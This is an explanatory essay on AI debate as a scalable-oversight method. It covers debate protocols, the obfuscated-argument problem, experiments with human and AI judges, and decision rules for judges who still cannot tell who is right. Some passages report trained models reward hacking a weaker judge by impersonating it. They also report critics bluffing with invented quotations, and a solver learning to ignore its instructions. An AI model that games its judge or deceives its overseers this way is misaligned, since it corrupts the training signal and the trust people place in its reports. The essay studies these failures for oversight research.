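Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One subclaim is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She does no better by saying that 90% is too high. Under the original rules, Bob would have to guess which subclaim was false, and Alice would win nine times out of ten.

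Alice also gets an initial reward, which is higher on average if Bob thinks her main answer is likely to be right. In the middle rounds, she can earn more by noticing when his new probabilities are inconsistent with the one he gave before. If she can't earn more this way, she does best by giving the right answer at the start.

Bob can defend himself without knowing the truth, as long as Alice can't distinguish his probabilities from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can produce such probabilities with effort comparable to hers. Their proof starts with equal probabilities for every possible set of answers and corrects them whenever Alice has a way to exploit them, which takes only a limited number of corrections. Nobody could follow this procedure in practice, because each correction requires knowing the right answers. It shows that a suitable strategy exists for Bob, but training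 would have to find one. The bound on his effort grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

The protection against a dishonest Alice holds on average over a set of questions, so she might still lie about a few without being caught. Bob's strategy also depends on hers, because the theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. Bob has an answer to any strategy Alice adopts, but he may need a different answer if she changes it.

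### What honest speakers lose

A dishonest Bob can use the same numbers against a true claim. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, but Bob gives each a 90% chance and says the main claim is false. Alice picks a subclaim and correctly says 90% is too low. She gains only 0.1, although Bob was completely wrong about the main claim. If each subclaim rests on ten more, he can spread his error across them and make each individual error even smaller.

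An honest Alice can therefore be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of turning out differently. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of changing, however the errors are arranged, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In the example, ρ is 10, because Bob needs only a 10% chance of error in each subclaim to make the conclusion certainly false.

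Alice needs only one stable argument, even if she knows many fragile ones. If she has none, she loses on average, even when her claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments that are unstable. (They first published the protocol in 2025 with a definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

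UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists other unsolved problems. The new rules don't let speakers offer counterarguments, which the original debate allowed. An honest Alice also has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue.

### Two thirds of the papers, or 50 out of 99

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes simpler rules for the same kind of argument. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive, meaning too few errors could overturn it. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and they repeat the process with that one. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

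Suppose everyone has agreed to accept a statistical assumption if most published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do, when in fact there is no majority. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, all of them among the two thirds she cited. Bob doesn't need to know which ones are wrong. If he picks a cited paper at random, his chance of exposing her is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4. The chance that ten independent draws all miss her errors is at most about 6%. If the judge initially gave Alice's claim a 50% chance of being true and she passes all ten checks, he should be about 95% confident that most papers support the assumption.

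Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. A single wrong paper would remove her majority. If there is only one, a random draw has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and ten independent draws would miss it 82% of the time. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under Li and colleagues' rules, he instead objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses whether or not she was telling the truth.

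The table shows how quickly sampling improves as the claimed majority grows, assuming there are many papers and really no majority:

| Share of papers Alice says support her | Lowest chance that one draw exposes her | Highest chance that ten draws miss | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 2% | 82% | 51 |
| 55% | 9% | 39% | 11 |
| 60% | 17% | 16% | 6 |
| Two thirds | 25% | 6% | 4 |
| 80% | 38% | 1% | 2.7 |
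| 100% | 50% | 0.1% | 2 |

The last column gives the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which is the ρ in the stability condition. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more. If errors in a set of subclaims would together overturn the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that satisfies this rule.

Bob then picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong form one of the sets that overturn it. Their weights add up to at least 1, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.

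The weights matter when some subclaims are more important than others. Suppose a drug works only if a laboratory measured the dose correctly and most of its many trials found a benefit. Alice says two thirds of them did. An error in the measurement could overturn the conclusion by itself, so the measurement gets a weight of 1, while the trials share a weight of 4. Bob therefore checks the measurement in one debate out of five. If he treated it like any single trial, he would hardly ever check it. Li and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues' robustness condition corresponds to a special case with equal weights.

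The saving is much larger when subclaims rest on further subclaims. Suppose the assumption depends on 99 papers, each paper on 99 claims, and each of those on 99 more. Checking everything at the bottom would take 99³, or 970,299, judgements, while a single debate needs only one human judgement. If ρ is 4 at every level, a debate catches a false main claim with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. One debate is weak evidence, but 64 debates would catch the lie at least 63% of the time, and 191 would catch it at least 95% of the time. With majorities of 50 out of 99 at every level, the chance of catching it in each debate could be as low as 1 in 125,000.

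These are worst-case guarantees, so they hold for every question, whatever Alice does. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning each speaker does best by playing honestly whatever the other does. If Alice's claim is true and she has a stable argument for it, she wins every debate by answering correctly. If her claim is false, Bob can catch her with overwhelming probability by following the rules in enough debates. Li and colleagues expect having a dominant strategy to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's strategy depends on Alice's.

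But to win every debate, an honest Alice must also be right about every subclaim that Bob might pick. If she sincerely misjudges 1% of the final claims, she will lose about 1% of the debates, while a liar might lose as few as 1.6%. The judge would probably need thousands of debates to tell the two apart, so this protocol works best when honest speakers make almost no mistakes.

### Could a better protocol need fewer checks?

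Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do essentially better as long as human judgement is a black box. They let an honest Bob work with the judge, show them the entire structure of the argument and allow them to question Alice as much as they like. If the argument has d levels, with a sensitivity of at least ρ at each split, the number of judgements needed is still at least:

(1 − 2 × error rate) × ρᵈ

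For three levels with ρ at 4 and an error rate of 5%, this comes to 58. If the judge and Bob check fewer claims, they are always too unlikely to look at some set of answers that would overturn the conclusion, and a deceiver could hide her lies in that set.

The limit includes judgements that Bob makes for himself. The basic version of doubly-efficient debate needs only one check by the judge, but Bob may have to examine every step before he knows which one to choose. The proof also assumes that the final claims are all separate questions, because one answer would settle them all if they were the same question.

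A protocol could beat this limit only if it used more than people's answers, for example some knowledge of how people reach those answers. The classical methods for formal proofs do something similar by using the rules of a computation. Li and colleagues think it is implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, because this would essentially mean reading the code that implements it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would be enough.

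### True claims with fragile arguments

Some true claims don't have a sturdy argument. A derivation with 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000, because an error in any step would undermine it. Alice can't avoid this by rearranging the steps. If she splits the derivation in half about ten times, each split has a ρ of only 2, but 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the judge needs at least as many debates as if she had listed all the steps at once. The contract that one bad clause can ruin has the same problem, even though researchers wanted these protocols for documents like it.

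Li and colleagues defend the restriction by saying that people should be "very suspicious" of sensitive arguments whose steps all rely on fuzzy human judgement. This seems right when the judgements are unreliable. If people judge each step correctly 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will get all 100 steps of a chain right only 37% of the time. By contrast, if people judge that 66 out of 99 papers support a claim, most of the papers still support it even if 16 of those 66 judgements are wrong, and at a 1% error rate people would usually misjudge about one paper. The rule against sensitive arguments therefore mostly excludes arguments that a judge shouldn't have trusted much anyway.

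The defence is less convincing when an argument has a great many steps, each almost certain. In mathematics, a computer can often check the proof instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that speakers could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and use debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems divide neatly into these two kinds. The claim that a bridge is safe, for example, fits neither kind if someone has to judge each weld and one bad weld would make the bridge unsafe.

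A speaker can sometimes make an argument less fragile. A programmer who wants to show that her code works could supply many overlapping tests, so that her case doesn't depend on any one of them. This takes extra work, and a true claim may not have enough independent evidence to support such an argument. So if Alice loses because her argument is too fragile, the judge should conclude only that this way of checking couldn't settle her claim, not that the claim is false.

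A sturdy argument also doesn't protect the judge from mistakes that people make consistently. Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, points out that the mathematical models assume a full check with human answers would give a safe result if it were practical. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also identifies systematic human error as a weak point. If reviewers always overlook a flaw that affects a quarter of the papers Alice cites, she can claim a two-thirds majority that doesn't exist. Even checking every paper, rather than ten at random, wouldn't expose her.

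## Do debates help real judges reach the truth?

The proofs about debate assume that the speakers argue well and that the judge settles the last claim correctly. Researchers have tested debate with real judges, both people and AI models. They choose questions whose answers they know, and either hide the evidence from the judge or pick a judge who lacks the skill to find the answer alone. Two speakers argue for different answers, and the researchers count how often the judge chooses the right one.

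Researchers then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with his accuracy without one. Without a debate, he might answer with no help or hear from a consultant, a single speaker who argues for one answer. In most experiments the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with him is right only half the time.

### Arguing about a story the judge can't read

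Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the first attempts with human speakers and judges failed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people hard questions about long texts that they had little time to read, and showed them one or two rounds of argument for each answer. The arguments didn't make them significantly more accurate.

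Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave judges no direct access to the texts, which were science fiction stories of around 28,000 characters. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The 19 people who took turns as speakers and judges included 12 members of New York University's debating team. Speakers had read the story and could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they were not invented. The judge could end the debate at any time, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

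Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. This is fairly modest evidence for debate, because the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) and the researchers added consultancies several months after the debates began, with a partly different group of speakers. But the debates were also shorter, at about two thirds the length of the consultancies.

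Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. For the judge's average accuracy to be 74%, honest consultants must have convinced him about 88% of the time. He was therefore about 2.2 times as likely to believe an honest consultant as a dishonest one (a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.40), so when he believed a consultant, he had about a 69% chance of being right.

The gap between debate and consultancy would shrink if consultants argued for the truth more often, and on these figures it would close if they did so about 86% of the time. Michael and colleagues chose a worst case, which makes sense for a judge who fears deception but exaggerates what debate would add to the advice of a mostly honest expert.

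Debate also helps less when the deceiver is unskilled. When the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, not a significant difference. GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

### Why quotations matter

Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues could check part of what they heard, because speakers could withhold verified quotations but couldn't forge them. This wasn't enough to protect judges from a consultant, who argued alone. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than two debaters combined, but in 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote it.

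Debaters needed to reveal only 3.5% of the story on average. But *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the project, points out that in a long enough debate, the debaters would quote the whole story, and the judge could read it and ignore their arguments. So some of the benefit comes from the debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

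If so, debate should help less when the judge already has the evidence, and later experiments found roughly that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models about stories hidden from the judge helped weaker judges, but the advantage over consultancy was smaller when the judge could see the passage. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave weak AI judges problems in mathematics, programming, logic and reasoning about images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these problems too, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

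Hearing both sides may matter more than hearing them reply to each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which the strongest alternative to debate tested was "double consultancy", where the judge gets a separate case for each answer. It also describes an experiment in which stronger AI consultants persuaded judges more often and made them less accurate. A judge with only one adviser may therefore do worse as the adviser improves, at least if the adviser is wrong half the time.

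### A critic who is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues' own experiment used only problems the judge could see in full. One AI model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argued for it. The same model also played a critic, who said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was right. The consultancies had no critic. The model never had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so consultancy was a fairer comparison than in the earlier experiments.

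The simplest way to score the judge would be to count correct verdicts. But if 80 of 100 proposed answers are right, a judge who approves all of them scores 80% without catching a single mistake. Elasky and colleagues instead use a measure called macro-F1. For "wrong" verdicts, they calculate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of answers the judge calls wrong that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that he catches. F1 combines the two, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "wrong" and "right" verdicts. The judge who approves everything gets 0.89 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so his macro-F1 is 0.44. If he caught ten of the 20 wrong answers and still approved all the right ones, his accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%, but his macro-F1 would rise to 0.80.

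Debate helped in three of the five pairings of speaker and judge. The last two columns of the table show how often a judge who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem itself:

| Speakers | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
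| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain in the top row to 7.3 points because it improved the judge's performance without a critic.

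Where debate helped, judges mainly became less likely to approve wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They were about as likely as before to reject right ones. The critic could give the judge something specific to look at, such as an input on which the program would fail.

In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to learn from it. These judges also stopped checking claims for themselves. When gpt-oss-20B heard from a critic, it tended to summarise what each speaker had said instead of working out who was right. It treated the critic's argument as testimony, and so lost the main benefit of an argument, which is that the judge can check the reasoning.

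Rebuttals made no measurable difference. When Elasky and colleagues removed them, the judges who had benefited from debate gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In the programming tasks, adding a second consultant didn't help either, so the gain from debate doesn't seem to come just from using more computing power. For a single verdict, one review by an independent critic may be enough.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In each pairing, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The pairings where debate helped also had the most capable models, and two of the three used the harder puzzles.

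The critics had no particular reason to deceive either, since they could agree with the proposer and the researchers hadn't trained them to win. This makes the experiment a better test of whether a second opinion catches honest errors than of whether an opponent exposes a liar.

### Training speakers to win

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a model trained on a judge's verdicts gets better at the task or only at pleasing the judge. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

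When the solver trained without an opponent, its reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth. The solver had learned tricks such as adding comments made to look like the judge's. It impersonated another participant in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts now stayed about as accurate for most of the training, and the solver kept its gains:

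| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's verdict alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy that the solver lost by learning from a judge rather than from known answers. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy didn't fall afterwards. Without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop the training.

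The critic wasn't especially honest, though. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Even then, it learned to quibble with the wording of problems and rarely conceded, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think speakers will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also point out that the word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

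The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, often by inventing quotations or claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' result, perhaps because a rebuttal is more useful when the critic is bluffing and the judge can't check for itself.

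Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn to persuade the judge. So a speaker that knows the answer and has every incentive to be honest can still struggle to convince a weaker judge.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but during training it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about its usual accuracy. The researchers call this a relatively mild test because a model with a learned tendency to mislead might be harder to correct.

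Debate seems to have improved the solver without making the arguments reliable. This may be because, when a critic will attack any solution, the solver's safest course is to make no real mistakes. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate works. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections.

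### Do speakers argue better for what they believe?

Debate would be safer if lying made speakers less persuasive. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), using 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They identified which side each of four AI models consistently took, then had the models debate each other from both sides. All four won more often when they argued for what they believed.

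The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have held the same opinions. In debates where both speakers wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing what the models that wrote them believed. It rated the arguments models made against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. None of these questions had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether sincere speakers lead judges to the truth.

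### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges knew nothing about the stories, so they began with no strong views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead used claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. GPT-4o played the speakers and could cite reference sources.

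Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half of their participants started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. The speakers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each participant heard one debate or one consultant and gave an answer before and after:

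| Judges | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after a consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream views on COVID-19 | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views on COVID-19 | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Little-known science and technology | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 70% of the time after a debate and 60% after a consultancy. The difference was clear among judges with mainstream views but not statistically significant among sceptics. The main benefit of debate was that judges seldom abandoned a right answer. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

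In Rahman and colleagues' data, a consultant's success in persuading a judge was only weak evidence that he was right. Judges agreed with the consultant about 84% of the time when he was right and 63% when he was wrong. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, and even that is partly due to what people already knew about COVID-19.

The gain in the bottom row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the people who heard debates happened to start further from the truth and ended up right only 58% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so the final difference of nine points could easily be due to chance. The result is evidence that debate improved people's answers, but not strong evidence that it beat consultancy. The speakers had no verified text to quote, which may be why these judges did so much worse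 than those in Michael and colleagues' study.

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several people who had heard debates. When they gave more weight to confident people's answers, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debates to 65% afterwards. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

A speaker's style can change the verdict too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models argue about which of two suspects was guilty in short detective stories. Without changing the facts of the case, they then rewrote one side to use jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to keep returning to information from early in the debate. Among 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that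 side was right. None of the four methods had a statistically significant effect by itself.

This probably overstates the problem for debate. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's speeches as they were, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. The experiment shows that human judges are vulnerable to these methods, but not how well an opponent could protect them. It also didn't test consultancies, where a single speaker might have gained even more from the same methods.

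### Can a model stand in for a human judge?

Much of the recent evidence comes from AI judges, which cost less than human judges and can judge thousands of debates. They are sometimes about as accurate as people. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ordinary AI judges were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, and people were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time.

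Debate can affect people and models differently even when their averages are similar. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people started at 41% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 at 85%. After a debate, Claude's accuracy fell to 79%, though this could have been chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, no better than guessing. Unlike the human judges, the larger models could already answer most of the questions, so their results mostly show how easily an argument can sway a judge who knows the answer.

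The researchers tried to make the models more like mistaken people by telling them to hold a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% afterwards. It may have found the honest speaker unconvincing, or it may just have been following the instruction. People with false beliefs aren't following an instruction, so the result is weak evidence about how stubborn they are.

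Speakers also learn the weaknesses of the judge they train against. Kenton and colleagues' solver did well by pretending to be the judge, which a human judge would probably find strange rather than convincing. A speaker trained against people might instead learn to flatter them or wear them out. How often a trained speaker fools a model is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would fool a person.

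Findings about how debates work are more likely to apply to human judges. A critic who knows no more than the judge can't teach a human judge much either, and a person who takes the critic's word loses the same protection that gpt-oss-20B did. If developers plan to use an AI judge in training, experiments with AI judges test the kind of judge they will use.

### Could these experiments reveal obfuscated arguments?

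Michael and colleagues had no significant problem with obfuscated arguments, which contain a few flaws that neither speaker can find. They classed only 4% of the debates that judges got wrong as hard for an attentive judge to follow. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest speaker had failed to use important evidence, and in 33%, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind. More careful speakers and judges could avoid many of these errors.

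But these questions gave a dishonest speaker little opportunity to make an obfuscated argument. Both speakers had the whole story, which took less than an hour to read. If one misdescribed it, the other could usually find the relevant passage and quote it. We would therefore expect Michael and colleagues' result whether or not obfuscated arguments are a serious problem on harder questions.

Their dishonest speakers may also have missed the best strategies. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is hard to detect, because someone would have to invent the better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. A trained model should find such lies more reliably than students with a few months of practice.

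The later experiments have a similar limit. A critic can refute a wrong program with one input on which it fails, without finding the faulty line. Elasky and colleagues say the theoretical concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their kind of debate. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, so a critic could work out the answer independently instead of finding the false step.

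Harder subjects would help, but only if the speakers also find them hard. The talk about Michael and colleagues' project describes GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions that experts in other fields mostly get wrong even after searching the web for half an hour. Such questions make the judge more dependent on the speakers, but two speakers who know the subject might still find each other's mistakes easily. To test for obfuscated arguments, researchers would need long arguments containing a mistake whose location they know but an honest speaker can't find. They could then see whether judges still side with the honest speaker when that speaker can only say that the other side must be wrong somewhere.

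## What can a judge do who still cannot tell?

A debate may end with one speaker insisting that the other must be wrong somewhere but unable to say where. If neither track records nor independent experts settle the matter, the judge may still have to decide whether to have a tooth filled or sign a contract without knowing whom to believe. All his options have drawbacks, and which is best depends mainly on how much a mistake would harm him and how much he can check.

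### Ignoring arguments that sound right

When the blogger Scott Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, as did the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) describes the policy he eventually adopted. If someone has a good argument that mainstream historians are wrong about the early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

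He calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments in some field convince him as often as true ones do, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should stick with what he believed before he heard it.

He could know this without knowing which arguments were true because he had also read other fringe authors, and several seemed to have overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted each other. The story of Noah's flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. If five incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least four false ones have convinced him. True arguments can't convince him much more often than false ones do, so the ratio can't be far above 1. A judge can test himself this way without checking any of the theories.

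People who follow this policy keep whatever they believed first. Alexander thinks uneducated people are right to reject anything that sounds weird, because almost anyone could argue them into almost anything. But he notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Suppose a woman from such a circle thinks there is a 10% chance that astrology is nonsense. Two independent arguments from honest speakers, each with the ratio of 4.75 from the first section's example, should raise this to 71%, but if she ignores arguments, she stays at 10%.

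Refusing to be moved by arguments also blocks true ones that matter. Alexander concedes that only people without this helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it. A law student researching the history of eugenics commented on a later version of the essay at Slate Star Codex that nearly everyone involved had convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. He may have seen through the arguments, or he may have just refused to be moved. But someone who already accepted eugenics could have used the same refusal to ignore its critics.

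Some of Alexander's readers thought he was giving up too easily. One wrote that she isn't a biologist but can see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and that people don't need to be fitness experts to catch arithmetic errors in a fitness book. Another reader replied that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax. Chris Hallquist said that when he followed the dispute between creationists and their critics, he could eventually tell who was right. Alexander answered that experts rebut creationists point by point, but historians rarely bother with pseudohistorians.

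Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. This seems about right, since a judge who can check the arithmetic or read a good reply from an expert has better options.

### How sure does the judge need to be?

A judge who ignores the arguments still has to act on his earlier opinion. Suppose an unnecessary filling costs a patient £100, while leaving a tooth that needs one costs him £900 in later treatment. If p is the chance that the tooth needs a filling, he loses (1 − p) × £100 on average by having it filled and p × £900 by leaving it. Filling is better if p is more than 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. In general:

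threshold = cost of acting on a false claim / (cost of acting on a false claim + cost of ignoring a true one)

| Chance that the tooth needs a filling | Average loss if he fills it | Average loss if he leaves it | Most that a perfect check is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | £98 | £18 | £18 |
| 10% | £90 | £90 | £90 |
| 50% | £50 | £450 | £50 |
| 90% | £10 | £810 | £10 |

A patient who thinks each dentist has a 50% chance of being right should still have the filling, because suspending judgement and leaving the tooth alone costs him £400 more on average. He can suspend judgement without losing much only if little can go wrong while he waits.

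The last column shows the loss he would still expect after choosing the better option, which is the most that further information could save him. A third opinion costing £60 isn't worth paying for at 50%, however uncertain he feels, but it might be at 10%, where the two options are equally good.

By the same formula, a judge who would convict only if guilt was at least 90% likely must think that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

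Deceivers can exploit a low threshold. A dentist who wants to drill may need only to raise the patient's belief from 5% to 10%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. He can also lower the threshold by exaggerating the danger. If he persuades the patient that neglecting the tooth would cost £9,900, the threshold falls to 1%.

Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify giving him money. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning, or met anyone who lives by it. A patient can partly protect himself by getting his estimate of the costs from someone other than the dentist who wants to drill.

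### Checking a few claims and punishing lies

A judge who hears many claims can discourage lies without checking every one. Suppose a speaker gains G if the judge believes a lie and loses F if the judge catches it, which happens with probability q. Lying doesn't pay if:

(1 − q) × G − q × F ≤ 0, which gives q ≥ G / (G + F)

If the gain from an undetected lie is 1 and the penalty for a detected one is 9, a 10% chance of detection is enough to cancel the expected gain from lying. If a check always exposes a lie, the judge can check one claim in ten, provided the speakers can't predict which. If a check exposes only half of lies, he must check one in five. If a full check would catch a lie only 2% of the time, as with the 20 random checks of a long argument, the penalty has to be 49 times the gain.

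Economists trace models of this kind to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In one version, an investor finances a firm's project, and only the firm knows what the project earned unless someone pays for an audit. If the firm could choose between several payments without an audit, it would always choose the smallest. So it has to pay a fixed amount when there is no audit, and an audit happens when the firm says it can't afford that amount. This is roughly how bonds and bankruptcy work.

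Townsend also showed that random audits can be better for both sides, because the threat of an audit keeps the firm honest and fewer audits cost less. If the firm's punishment could be severe enough, audits could become as rare as anyone liked, but they could never stop altogether, because the firm would then have nothing to fear.

Very large penalties are often impractical. A fraudster may not have 49 times what he hopes to gain, or may have disappeared by the time anyone checks. Large penalties also make mistaken checks more harmful to honest speakers. If checks wrongly condemn 1% of true claims and the penalty is 49 times the gain, an honest speaker loses about half of that gain on average and may prefer to say nothing.

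The judge may also be tempted to stop checking. Suppose a check costs him £10 and a lie he believes costs him £200. If every check works, checking is worth the money only when more than 5% of claims are lies. Once the penalties deter nearly everyone, he would rather save the £10, and then speakers have a reason to lie again. He must therefore commit to checks that usually find nothing, or accept that some speakers will lie.

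Cheaper checks can also make speakers less forthcoming. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a speaker who addresses many people, each of whom can pay to verify what he says. In this model, when verification gets cheaper, the speaker's best strategy is to reveal less publicly, because information that leads to extreme beliefs invites scrutiny. His listeners don't necessarily end up knowing less, since more of them check for themselves.

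### Which point should the judge check?

Even without penalties, a judge who can check only one thing can do better by choosing it well. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes an employer who wants to hire a worker if the worker's average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but who has time to interview only one of the two former bosses. Suppose performance in each job is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer wants an average of at least 1/2.

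If the employer always asks about the first job and hires anyone who scored at least 1/2, he makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. If he instead lets the worker choose the job and requires a score of at least 2/3, he is wrong only about 17% of the time. The standard is higher because the worker will choose the job he scored higher on. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule leads to fewer mistakes.

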